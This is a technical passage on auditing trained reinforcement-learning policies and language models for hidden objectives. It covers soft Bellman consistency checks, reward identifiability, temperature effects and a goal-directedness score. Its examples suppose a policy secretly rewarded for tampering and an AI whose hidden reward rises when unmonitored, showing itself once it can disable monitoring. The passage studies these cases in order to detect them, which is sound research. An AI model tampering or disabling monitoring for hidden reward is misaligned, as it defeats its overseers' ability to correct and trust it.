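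In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero with search quickly learned to play optimally. When Grupen removed the search and sampled moves directly from the policy head, the program played considerably worse. The value head was also far from optimal, with the largest errors in positions that rarely or never came up in training. In some positions, the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. Search had hidden the faults of both heads, so good play did not guarantee that either was accurate.

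The larger games have too many positions to check one by one. Grupen therefore made AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself while always choosing the move it rated worst, which led it to unfamiliar positions. Grupen then kept the endgame positions in which the squared error of the predicted value exceeded 1. The largest possible squared error is 4, as when AlphaZero confidently predicts a loss in a won position.

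Grupen also trained VISA-VIS, a modified AlphaZero. During training, it sometimes selects moves with the softmax over values instead of the search. It also trains on rotated, mirrored or color-swapped copies of positions, choosing the copy whose predicted value differs most from the original's.

| Game | Positions | Divergence, AlphaZero | Divergence, VISA-VIS | Value error, AlphaZero | Value error, VISA-VIS |
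|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 1.41 | 0.327 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 0.975 | 0.425 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

The modification reduced the divergence by 76% in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and by 56.5% in Connect Four. Some reduction was to be expected, since the new training method uses the same softmax as the measurement. But the value errors also fell by about half, and the modified program's policy head played better tic-tac-toe without search.

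Here the disagreement clearly came mainly from a poor critic and partly from an imperfect policy. Grupen selected these positions because the value head was wrong about them. The two heads are part of one program, which training rewarded only for winning, and nothing in the results suggests that the policy was optimizing for anything else. But an auditor who didn't know the true values would have seen the policy giving high probability to moves that its value head scored as losing, a pattern that a hidden objective could also produce.

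One result complicates this explanation. Grupen trained another version of AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe from random starting positions, so that it saw every position. Its value head was more accurate than ordinary AlphaZero's, with no errors above 3, but its divergence was higher.

Grupen concludes that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. The softmax temperature may also have contributed to the measured divergence. The measurement uses a temperature of 1, and values range only from −1 to 1, so the softmax can make a winning move at most about 7.4 times as likely as a losing one. In a position with one winning move and four losing ones, the softmax gives the winning move a probability of only 0.65, even with perfect values. A perfect policy chooses that move every time, so the divergence is 0.43 even though both heads are perfect. This is larger than either VISA-VIS figure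 in the table.

### Disagreement without a different goal

Even a well-trained actor and critic may differ, because they need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an inspector on an assembly line who accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. To choose correctly, the actor only needs to know whether the part in front of it is defective. The critic has to predict the total reward still to come, so it also needs to know how many parts are left and how many are likely to be defective.

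The researchers compared programs in which the actor and critic share most of a network with programs that give each its own. In a PPO program trained on Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun, using separate networks increased the critic's information about which training level it was in by 35% and reduced the actor's by 20%. A critic that recognizes particular levels can be accurate on those levels and fail on new ones, while the actor continues to play well. In an audit, that failure would appear as a spread of residuals on unfamiliar inputs, even though the goal had not changed. Langosco and colleagues used a shared network in their CoinRun program, so this finding does not directly explain their result.

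A possible remedy is to look for the policy's values inside the policy network. *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* searches there with linear probes, simple readouts trained on a network's internal activations. The policy network probably contains some value information, since Garcin and colleagues report that separation also increased the actor's information about future returns, by 37%. But those were returns under the training reward, and a probe also needs target values to learn from. If the targets come from the stated reward, the probe learns to predict the same values as the value head. To train it on the hidden reward's values, the auditor would already have to know the hidden reward.

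## The view that consistency cannot identify an objective

Skeptics argue that the soft Bellman check would be uninformative even with an accurate value head, because it can't fail unless the auditor already knows something about the reward. If the reward is unconstrained, the implied reward always makes every residual zero.

With n states and k actions, the nk unknown rewards can always satisfy the nk consistency conditions. If the value function is also unknown, it adds n free values, so a family of rewards fits the same policy.

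### The family of rewards behind one policy

Potential shaping generates this family. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)].

Kang proves that the soft-optimal policy stays the same. Let Q and V be the soft-optimal values for r, and try Q̃ = Q + Φ for the new reward. Adding Φ(s) to the Q of every action in a state raises the log-sum-exp by the same amount, so Ṽ = V + Φ. Then

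r̃(s,a) + γE[Ṽ(s′)] = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] + Φ(s) = Q̃(s,a).

So Q̃ solves the soft Bellman equation for r̃, and it is the only solution when γ < 1. The policy depends only on Q̃ − Ṽ, which equals Q − V.

No reward outside this family gives the same policy. If r₁ and r₂ give the same policy, we can write each as an implied reward and subtract. The β log π terms cancel, leaving a shaping term with Φ = V₁ − V₂. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and the entropy-regularized version to Cao and colleagues.

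The two-state example shows how different these rewards can look. The policy here is soft-optimal for a hidden reward of 3 for tampering, with β = γ = 1. The rewards in each column below produce exactly the same action probabilities.

| Action | Hidden reward | Reward if V is 0 everywhere | Reward if tampering earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 1 | −2.41 | 1 |
| long | 0 | −0.09 | 3 |
| finish | 2 | −1.31 | −1 |
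| tamper | 3 | −0.31 | 0 |

The middle column is the logarithm of the policy's probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) points out that a policy π is always optimal for the reward β log π, with a value function of zero. The last column would mislead an auditor badly, because it gives tampering the stated reward of 0 and suggests that the policy favors long routes.

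However, the differences in total reward between complete episodes are the same in all three columns. "Long" followed by "tamper" earns 1 more than "long" followed by "finish", and 2 more than "short". Shaping moves reward between the steps of an episode without changing which episodes earn more. A soft-optimal language model's probabilities are therefore enough to compare two complete answers to a prompt, and the ambiguity is much less serious than the skeptics' general claim implies.

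### Consistency by construction

Some methods for recovering rewards guarantee a perfect result on the check. IQ-Learn calculates its reward from its Q-function using the soft Bellman equation, so the two satisfy that equation regardless of how long the method trains or what data it uses. Their consistency only confirms that the arithmetic is correct. The same is true of the endogenous reward that Li and colleagues compute from a language model's logits. The evidence for IQ-Learn is that its rewards correlated with true rewards that the method was never given.

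Adversarial IRL, another method that Kang analyzes, is designed to separate the reward from the shaping term during training. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learned policy, using a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to recover the reward and h the potential. But at the exact optimum the score equals the expert's log π(a|s), so it adds no information beyond the action probabilities. Kang shows that g matches the true reward up to a constant, but this guarantee requires that the reward depend only on the state, that transitions be deterministic, that the states be suitably linked, and that training reach the exact optimum.

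### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) study how much unlimited data would help identify the reward. For each of several kinds of data, they work out every change to the reward that would leave the data the same. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which introduces another ambiguity they call S′-redistribution. This moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed.

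| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Soft Q-function | S′-redistribution |
| Soft-optimal policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| All optimal actions, without a softmax | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Total reward of every possible episode | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with one constant Φ at every start; rewards of unreachable transitions |
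| Noisy comparisons of episode fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions |

The first two rows show what a value head could add. If β is known and the head outputs the policy's own soft values, then V + β log π is the soft Q-function, and the shaping ambiguity disappears, but the redistribution ambiguity remains. Suppose a language model calls a search tool that works half the time. A reward of 1 for every call has the same average as a reward of −1 when the tool works and 3 when it fails, so Q, V and the policy are identical under both. If the developers then repair the tool so that it works 90% of the time, the average reward for a call is still 1 in the first case but −0.6 in the second, and the two rewards no longer have the same optimal policy.

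Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data don't determine how reward is distributed among the possible next states, they put no limit on the average reward for any state and action whose transition probabilities change in a new environment. The problem does not arise if we assume that reward depends only on the state and action, or for plain text in a fixed environment, where each token leads to only one next state.

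The last row depends on the form of the noise. If people choose between fragments with softmax probabilities, how often they make mistakes reveals how large the differences in reward are. Perfectly reliable comparisons would reveal only the order of the rewards. Softmax policies are informative for the same reason, but the inferences are wrong if the choices follow some other rule.

Ambiguity about which shaped version of a reward is the true one matters only for some purposes. Someone training another policy in the same environment can use any version, since they all lead to the same policy. But the versions can assign different rewards to tampering, so an auditor who wants to know whether tampering itself earns reward can't rely on an arbitrary one.

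### Separating goals from ways of choosing

So far we have assumed that the policy is soft-optimal for something. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They had humans in mind, whose choices reflect many biases as well as their goals. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. Even perfect observation of the agent reveals only its policy, π = p(R). For every reward there is a planner that produces this policy, such as one that ignores its input and always returns π, so the policy doesn't rule out any reward.

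The usual way out is to prefer the simplest explanation, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. They show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
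- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

The proof starts from the simplest planner and reward that fit. A program can apply that planner to that reward to get π, and a few more lines turn π into any of the explanations above, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest. By a similar argument, reversing the sign of the reward and adding a second reversal to the planner gives an agent with the opposite goal and the same behavior, at almost no extra length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an agent that pursues R from one whose goal is −R but who always acts against it.

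The soft Bellman check avoids the problem by fixing the planner. Its formula for the implied reward assumes that the policy soft-maximizes at temperature β with discount γ. Assuming a different planner would imply different rewards from the same probabilities. In the two-state example, the hidden reward for "long" is 1 lower than for "short". If the policy considered only immediate reward (γ = 0), the reward for "long" would have to be 2.31 higher than for "short" to produce the same probabilities. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume that policies consider only immediate reward.

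The simplicity argument has gaps. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are nearly as short as the shortest one, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. They support the conjecture by citing the complexity of human biases and evidence that people disagree about what is rational. Their result also depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could make any chosen explanation short. The shortest program for π might also work by applying a sensible planner to a sensible reward, in which case a search for short programs would find those components inside π. This seems more likely if π comes from a program that plans explicitly than if it comes from a person, but the explanation that reverses the signs of both planner and reward would still be nearly as short.

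Developers also know things about a trained policy that nobody knows about a person, including the training objective, β and the reference policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about goals or rationality that observation cannot supply. The training procedure gives a factual reason to assume that a trained policy is soft-optimal. But that reason is weak if training stopped early or conditions have changed, and auditors often most want an answer in those cases.

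How much the ambiguity matters depends on the auditor's goal. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares it with the choice between two versions of general relativity that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either version, but someone who attributes the wrong preferences to an agent might try to help it and do the reverse of what it wants. Auditors are often in the physicist's position because they want to predict behavior. They also never see a complete policy, so two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on the next one, and another test can then separate them.

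### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

Armstrong and Mindermann still describe every agent as having a reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a policy trained on a reward generally doesn't pursue that reward. During training, reward changes the network's weights, which makes the network more likely to repeat certain actions in similar situations. This process doesn't require the network to represent the reward or to choose actions to get it.

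Turner gives the example of a program whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The resulting updates strengthen the computations that led the program to do so, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. The program might later learn that the button causes the updates and still have no motive for pressing it. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing the task.

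Turner answers the objection that training selects for high-reward policies by arguing that it selects just as strongly for whatever correlates with reward. If the goal is the only red object and reaching it is the only way to get reward, training also favors reaching red objects. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the optimal policy, but Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where a program that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

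This limits what even a perfect result on the check could establish. A policy that seeks trash cans, or a set of habits with no objective, can have the same probabilities as an optimal policy on every input tested.

Turner later added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which learn without planning through a model of the environment. *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes a disagreement over how far the argument extends, in which the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The post is a request for proofs or experiments that would show when this is so. AlphaZero with search is a plausible case, because it looks ahead for positions with high predicted value before it moves.

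Language models are a harder case. Turner says the essay does not analyze reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and grading, so it may already contain computations about being graded, which the first updates could strengthen. That makes reward-seeking more likely than in the trash example, though it doesn't show that it happens.

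An auditor might also reply that the policy's motives do not matter. An implied reward is useful if it predicts what the policy will do on new inputs, whether or not the network contains anything like it. By Turner's argument, such predictions are most likely to fail on inputs where the reward is separated from the features that usually accompany it, as when the coin in CoinRun was moved away from the end wall.

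### Assumptions that let the check fail

Knowing something about the reward removes unknowns, which leaves some conditions that the policy and value function could violate. The table counts these conditions for a typical environment where every state has k actions.

| Assumption about the reward | Unknown rewards | Conditions that can fail, with V measured | Conditions that can fail, with the policy alone |
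|---|---|---|---|
| None | nk | 0 | 0 |
| One action's reward is known in each state | n(k − 1) | n | 0 |
| The reward depends only on the state | n | n(k − 1) | about n(k − 2) |
| The whole reward is known | 0 | nk | n(k − 1) |

Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, as Magnac and Thesmar did. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, that action is "replace the engine", whose cost is part of the model. Call the action a* and put its known reward into the consistency condition:

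V(s) = r(s,a*) + γE[V(s′) | s,a*] − β log π(a*|s).

The only unknown on the right-hand side is the value of the next state. For γ < 1, only one function V solves this equation in every state, and that V determines the rewards of all the other actions.

In the two-state example, this recovers the hidden reward without a value head. Suppose we know that "short" earns 1 and "finish" earns 2. Then V(s1) = 2 − log 0.269 = 3.31 and V(s0) = 1 − log 0.090 = 3.41. These are the policy's own soft values, so they give the correct hidden rewards of 3 for tampering and 0 for "long". The critic trained on the stated reward gave 1.12 for s1 and 1.41 for s0, so it fails the test in both states.

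But the known reward must be the one the policy is optimizing. If we trusted the stated reward of 0 for tampering, the same calculation would give the misleading last column of the earlier table. The auditor has to choose an action whose reward is the same under the hidden objective, without knowing what that objective is.

For a language model, a natural choice is the token that ends the answer, because an auditor can stop the text at any point and have the grader score it. With a KL penalty, the value at that point should be this score minus β log(π(end|s)/π_ref(end|s)). But in the middle of a sentence both probabilities are tiny, and training does little to make their ratio accurate.

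If the reward depends only on the state, a policy can prefer one action to another only because it leads somewhere better. Cao and colleagues express this as

β log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ( E[V(s′) | s,a] − E[V(s′) | s,b] ).

In most environments these equations far outnumber the values, so for some policies no V satisfies them all. When a solution exists and transitions are deterministic, the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if a chain of direct links connects every pair of states. Two states are directly linked if different actions in some state lead to them.

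Text doesn't meet this condition because each partial answer has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so nothing links the continuations of different texts. We can always choose values for the continuations that fit the policy, with a separate free constant for each set of continuations. We therefore can't test for a state-only reward using a language model's probabilities alone. We can if we also measure V, because the value head must then be consistent with the policy for every pair of possible next tokens.

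Another approach is to observe two policies that are optimal for the same reward under different conditions. Each policy gives a formula for the reward, and setting the formulas equal produces nk equations in 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that different discount factors or sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check, which is that 2n − 1 of the equations must be independent.

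When only the discount differs, Rolland and colleagues' condition is the same as the one for state-only rewards, so it fails for text too. For example, with two-token texts and a two-token vocabulary, there are seven states, counting the empty text, and the condition requires six independent equations where only three exist. Setting the value of finished texts to zero helps, but not enough once texts are three tokens long. In practice, if the discounts are close together, small errors in the estimated probabilities can also become large errors in the reward. Someone would also have to train a second model and be confident that it had acquired the same hidden objective.

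Observing policies in different environments also can't always identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of the actions and the rest of the state, as the weather does, no number of policies can identify the full reward. Adding a reward that depends only on that part doesn't change any choice. This is usually harmless, but the hidden reward could be higher when nobody is monitoring the system. Behavior can't reveal this while no action affects monitoring, but the reward starts to affect behavior once the system can turn monitoring off.

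### When the reward comes only at the end

Language-model training often supplies a useful assumption by itself, because the grader scores only finished answers. For every earlier token, the consistency condition is then

β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = V(s′) − V(s).

Adding these equations from the prompt x to any partial answer s gives

V(s) = V(x) + β log( π(s|x)/π_ref(s|x) ),

where π(s|x) is the probability of the whole partial answer. One starting value and the two models' probabilities thus determine the correct value at every later token. A value head can disagree at any of them.

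Without a measured value function, the assumption has no content. Take any language model and use the last equation to define V. Then

Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(V(s′)/β) = exp(V(s)/β) Σₐ π(a|s) = exp(V(s)/β),

which is the soft Bellman equation with no reward before the end. For a finished answer, the same formula gives the final reward. Every language model whose probabilities are positive is therefore soft-optimal for some reward that comes only at the end. This works because only one route leads to each partial answer. In a board game, different moves can lead to the same position, and the values calculated along the different routes would have to agree.

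A real model can fail the test if it has a value head. Suppose β = 0.1 and the head's output falls from 0.60 to 0.55 at a token that the grader doesn't score. To pass, the model must make that token 0.61 times as likely as the reference model does. If it makes the token three times as likely instead, the implied reward is 0.1 × log 3 + 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.16 rather than zero.

Some value heads would fail the consistency test whatever the policy did. No probability exceeds 1, so the value can't rise at a token by more than −β log π_ref(a|s). If the reference model gives a token probability 0.9, the largest possible rise is 0.011. A head whose output rises by 0.2 there can't be the soft value of any policy at this β if the reward comes only at the end.

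A policy can pass the test even if its final reward is not the intended one. For example, a policy that is soft-optimal for a flattery score at the end of each answer would pass if its value head had learned the corresponding soft values. To catch this, the auditor must also compare the implied final reward with the grader's scores.

That comparison can fail even if the policy was trained on the stated reward. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the reference model is correct 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, a soft-optimal policy would be correct 99.6% of the time. Now suppose training stops when the policy is correct 60% of the time, with every correct answer 60 times as likely as under the reference model and every wrong answer 0.40 times as likely. The implied difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is 0.1 × log(60/0.40), or 0.50, which is half the stated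 difference. The policy might be optimizing a reward that gives correctness half as much weight, training might be incomplete, or the auditor might have the wrong β. At β = 0.2, the same probabilities imply the stated difference of 1.

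## Whether checking at several temperatures adds information

Because the implied reward depends on β, an auditor who is unsure of β might want to repeat the check at several temperatures. Sampling the finished model at another T takes little compute, but it adds nothing if the auditor can already read the model's probabilities. Training a second model at another β takes much more compute and adds a real test, although it still leaves many possible rewards.

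### Sampling at another T and training at another β

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that this gives the same result whether we start from the probabilities or from the network's raw scores. We can therefore calculate the probabilities at every other T from those at T = 1. Multiplying log π_T by T recovers the original log-probabilities, up to a constant in each state that cancels when we compare actions.

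A higher T can still help an auditor who sees only the model's outputs. An action that is a million times less likely than another at T = 1 is only a thousand times less likely at T = 2, so it might appear in a few thousand samples. The model also reaches states it would otherwise rarely visit.

Training at another β changes the policy in a different way. In the two-state example with the stated reward:

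| Policy | Probability of "long" in s0 | Probability of "finish" in s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal at β = 1, sampled at T = 1 | 0.755 | 0.881 |
| Optimal at β = 1, sampled at T = 2 | 0.637 | 0.731 |
| Optimal at β = 2, sampled at T = 1 | 0.693 | 0.731 |

The last two rows agree in s1 because both actions there end the episode. Their Q-values equal their rewards, so raising β from 1 to 2 and sampling at T = 2 both halve the difference in log-probability. In s0, the value of "long" includes V(s1), which contains an entropy bonus. Raising β from 1 to 2 increases V(s1) from 2.13 to 2.63, which makes "long" more attractive. Sampling at T = 2 still uses the old value of 2.13.

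Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the same mismatch in a statistical setting in *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning*. One way to smooth an optimal policy is to solve for the ordinary optimal Q-values and then apply a softmax. They object that this changes the actions taken in later states without recalculating what those states are worth. They instead find Q-values that both generate the softmax policy and correctly predict its returns. Those returns include no entropy bonus, so the policy is not soft-optimal in the sense used here, but the reason for recalculating is the same.

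For deterministic tasks with γ = 1, the optimal policy at β gives each complete episode a probability proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the episode's total reward. Retraining with β doubled therefore has the same effect as taking the square root of every episode's probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Ordinary sampling applies the temperature at each step rather than to whole episodes.

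*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) calls step-by-step temperature scaling "myopic" and gives an example. A language model answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with probability 0.3 each, and something irrelevant with probability 0.1. If we treat the irrelevant answers as one outcome, applying T = 0.5 to complete answers gives each sensible answer a probability of 0.32. Applying it to each token instead gives the two "tap" answers 0.39 each and "close door" only 0.20, because the two "tap" answers share a first token.

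Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) derive the exact correction in *Scalable Power Sampling*. It multiplies each token's probability, raised to the power 1/T, by a factor: the sum of the probabilities of all possible completions after that token, each raised to the same power. They state the result for temperatures below 1, but the algebra also works above 1. In the two-state example at T = 2, the factor for "long" is √0.881 + √0.119 = 1.28, and the factor for "short" is 1 because nothing follows it. Including these factors changes the probability of "long" from 0.637 to 0.693. A language model has too many possible completions to sum over, so Ji and colleagues estimate the factor from sampled continuations.

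Raising the temperature at each step does not always make the whole text more random. In a two-token example from Mattei and Loureiro, raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the text from 1.08 to 1.05. The slightly more likely first token leaves the second token uncertain, while the less likely one almost determines it. A higher temperature makes the less likely first token more common.

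A KL penalty adds another difference, which appears even on the last token. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that the optimal policy at β/λ gives a complete answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) π(y|x)^λ,

where π is the optimal policy at β. Suppose the reference policy gives two final tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training makes them equally likely. Sampling at T = 2 leaves them equally likely. Training at twice the β would instead give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, because a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference.

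Confusing T with β can create a false residual. Suppose an auditor receives the T = 2 probabilities from the table and treats them as a policy trained at β = 2. Using the correct soft values for β = 2, the auditor would infer that "long" earns 1.50 less than "short", when the real difference is 1. The value head is also specific to a sampling temperature. In s1, a critic that predicts only reward should output 1.76 for the policy at T = 1 but 1.46 at T = 2.

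### Two policies trained at different values of β

Suppose developers train one policy at β₁ and another at β₂ with the same reward and discount, and both reach the optimum. As with two discounts, setting the two policies' implied rewards equal gives

β₁ log π₁(a|s) − β₂ log π₂(a|s) = D(s) − γE[D(s′)],

where D = V₂ − V₁ is the difference between the two soft values. With a KL penalty, log(π/π_ref) replaces log π on the left.

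The left-hand side depends only on the two policies' probabilities. There are nk equations but only n unknown values of D, so for γ < 1, n(k − 1) conditions can fail. The test doesn't require a value head or a known reward.

A second policy at a different temperature does not narrow down the possible rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that potential shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged at every temperature. Adding any Φ to V₁, V₂ and the reward in the usual way also leaves D unchanged. A second temperature is therefore less informative than a second discount or a different environment, either of which can remove the shaping ambiguity under the right conditions. It can still test the assumption that a single reward, soft-maximized at two temperatures, produced both policies.

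For text, the test takes a simpler form. Adding the equations along a complete answer leaves

β₁ log π₁(y|x) − β₂ log π₂(y|x) = D(x),

which must be the same for every answer to a prompt. In the two-state example with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, the left-hand side is 0.95 for all three episodes. If we replace the second policy with the first one sampled at T = 2, it becomes 0.62 for "short" and 1.12 for the two episodes that start with "long". The test therefore detects that nobody retrained the second policy.

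Checking at several temperatures can also separate some habits from rewards. Suppose the policy trained at β = 1 tampers 73.1% of the time in s1. If a reward explains this, tampering must earn 1 more than finishing, and the policy trained at β = 2 should tamper 62.2% of the time. If the second policy also tampers 73.1% of the time, the implied difference doubles to 2, so no single reward explains both policies. More generally, a habit that stays the same at every temperature implies a reward difference proportional to β.

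Policies with a hidden objective can still pass, because the test does not use the stated reward. For example, two policies that are both soft-optimal for a reward of 3 for tampering satisfy every condition. Policies can also fail for uninteresting reasons, such as one run stopping further from its optimum than the other, or the two runs generalizing differently. If they generalized differently, the second model would not even be evidence about the first one's objective.

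Liu and colleagues ran something close to this test, although their aim was to avoid retraining models, not to audit them. Their formula for complete answers is the two-temperature condition in another form. They approximated it one token at a time by mixing the log-probabilities of the trained and reference models, then compared the mixture with models they had retrained.

One experiment used T5-small, a language model, trained to write summaries whose length fell in a target range. The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths. Another experiment used T5-Large, trained at β = 0.1 to summarize Reddit posts, and compared mixtures with retrained models for β between 0.01 and 0.2. A separate language model judged summaries of 1,000 test posts, and the mixtures and retrained models had similar win rates against the reference model.

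This is some evidence that one reward explains training at several temperatures, but lengths and win rates are coarse measures. Two models can match on both while giving very different probabilities to a rare action, and a hidden objective might show up only in those probabilities.

### Assuming the wrong β

An auditor who knows nothing about the reward cannot determine β from a policy alone. Doubling both the reward and β doubles Q and V, so Q/β and the action probabilities stay the same. An auditor who assumes twice the true β will therefore infer differences in total reward between complete episodes that are twice their true size, but will still rank the episodes correctly.

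The rewards of individual actions can go wrong in a more misleading way when the auditor has a value head. If the value head outputs the correct soft values and the auditor assumes cβ instead of β, the residual of each action is

(c − 1) β log π(a|s).

The table applies this to the policy that is optimal for the stated reward at β = 1, using its correct soft values.

| Action | Stated reward | Implied reward if β = 0.5 | Implied reward if β = 2 |
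|---|---|---|---|
| short | 1 | 1.70 | −0.41 |
| long | 0 | 0.14 | −0.28 |
| finish | 2 | 2.06 | 1.87 |
| tamper | 0 | 1.06 | −2.13 |

If the assumed β is too small, improbable actions appear to receive hidden reward. In this example, tampering has the largest residual, even though the policy is exactly optimal for a reward function that gives no reward for tampering. With a KL penalty, the error is instead proportional to log(π/π_ref), so assuming too large a β makes the tokens that training favored appear to receive extra reward.

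The error is recognizable because the residuals are proportional to the log-probabilities. An auditor who trusts the stated reward and the value head could plot the residuals against the log-probabilities and estimate β from the slope. But if the auditor chooses β to make the residuals small, that choice may hide part of a real discrepancy.

Skalse and Abate ask more generally how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when the assumed model of behavior is wrong. To compare two rewards, they remove the differences that shaping and S′-redistribution can create, rescale each reward to length one, and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite.

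| Mistake in the assumed model | What Skalse and Abate prove for entropy-regularized policies |
|---|---|
| Wrong temperature | The error is always 0 |
| Wrong discount | No guarantee of an error below 0.5, however small the mistake |
| Wrong transition probabilities | No guarantee of an error below 0.5, however small the mistake |
| Small changes to the policy | No guarantee of an error below 1, however small the changes |

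The first row is only partly reassuring because the comparison ignores the reward's scale and how shaping distributes reward among steps, which are the two things a wrong β distorts. Both wrong columns in the previous table have an error of 0 by this measure, yet an auditor who used them to check whether tampering earns reward would get two different wrong answers.

To see why the result for discounts holds, suppose the true discount is 0.99 and the auditor assumes 0.999. Adding Φ(s) − 0.99E[Φ(s′)] to the true reward doesn't change the policy, so the auditor infers the same reward either way. But at a discount of 0.999, this addition is an ordinary shaping term plus 0.009E[Φ(s′)], which is a real incentive to reach states where Φ is high. Since Φ can be as large as we like, the true rewards with and without the addition can be very different, and the inferred reward can't be close to both.

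Small policy changes matter because they can be all that distinguishes optimizing a reward from optimizing its negative. As both rewards shrink toward zero, their optimal policies approach the uniform policy, so a tiny measurement error is enough to mistake one for the other, even though the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of them. For plain text, the discount is normally 1 and the transitions are known exactly, so two of the four mistakes are easy to avoid. Small errors in the policy are hard to avoid because every training run stops short of the optimum. These errors matter most where training has barely moved the policy from the reference.

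### Scoring a goal at its best temperature

Another way to deal with an unknown temperature is to try all of them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* does this with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is computed for a goal that the investigator proposes. Among the soft-optimal policies for that goal at every temperature, MEG uses the one that best predicts the observed actions. The score is the average log-probability this policy gives those actions minus the average under uniform guessing, summed over decisions.

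In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks toward it 80% of the time. The proposed goal is worth 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Writing b for the inverse temperature 1/β, a soft-optimal mouse approaches the cheese with probability

e^b / (e^b + e^−b).

This equals 0.8 when b = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing at random. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always walked to the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69.

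Fitting the temperature makes the score independent of the goal's scale. If the cheese were worth 2 and missing it were worth −2, the best b would be half as large and the score would still be 0.19. With b fixed at 1, doubling the values would change the score even if the mouse behaved the same way.

MEG needs no value head because the investigator calculates soft values for the proposed goal. This avoids using a critic that learned to predict a different reward. MEG can use either the policy's probabilities or a record of its actions. However, the investigator must propose a goal and be able to run policies in the environment.

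For the policy with the hidden reward in the two-state example, the hidden reward scores 0.49 nats per episode and the stated reward scores 0.36. The difference of 0.13 adds up over episodes, so 100 episodes would typically favor the hidden reward by a factor of about 400,000. However, an investigator who never thought of the hidden reward would see only the score of 0.36. Shaped versions of the hidden reward would also score 0.49.

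The stated reward scores as high as 0.36 because MEG allows negative temperatures, at which a policy favors low-reward actions. This policy earns 0.58 of stated reward per episode, while the most random policy earns 1.00, so the best fit models it as avoiding the stated reward. The paper acknowledges that a policy that reliably fails can score as high as one that reliably succeeds, and suggests making the score negative for policies that do worse than random.

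Its experiments use CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the reward is 10 at the goal, -10 on cliff squares and -1 on every other square. Wind sometimes pushes the agent toward the cliff. The paper measures MEG for the environment's reward and for the highest-scoring reward found using a small neural network.

| Policy | MEG, environment's reward | MEG, best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
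| Optimal, goal region of length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
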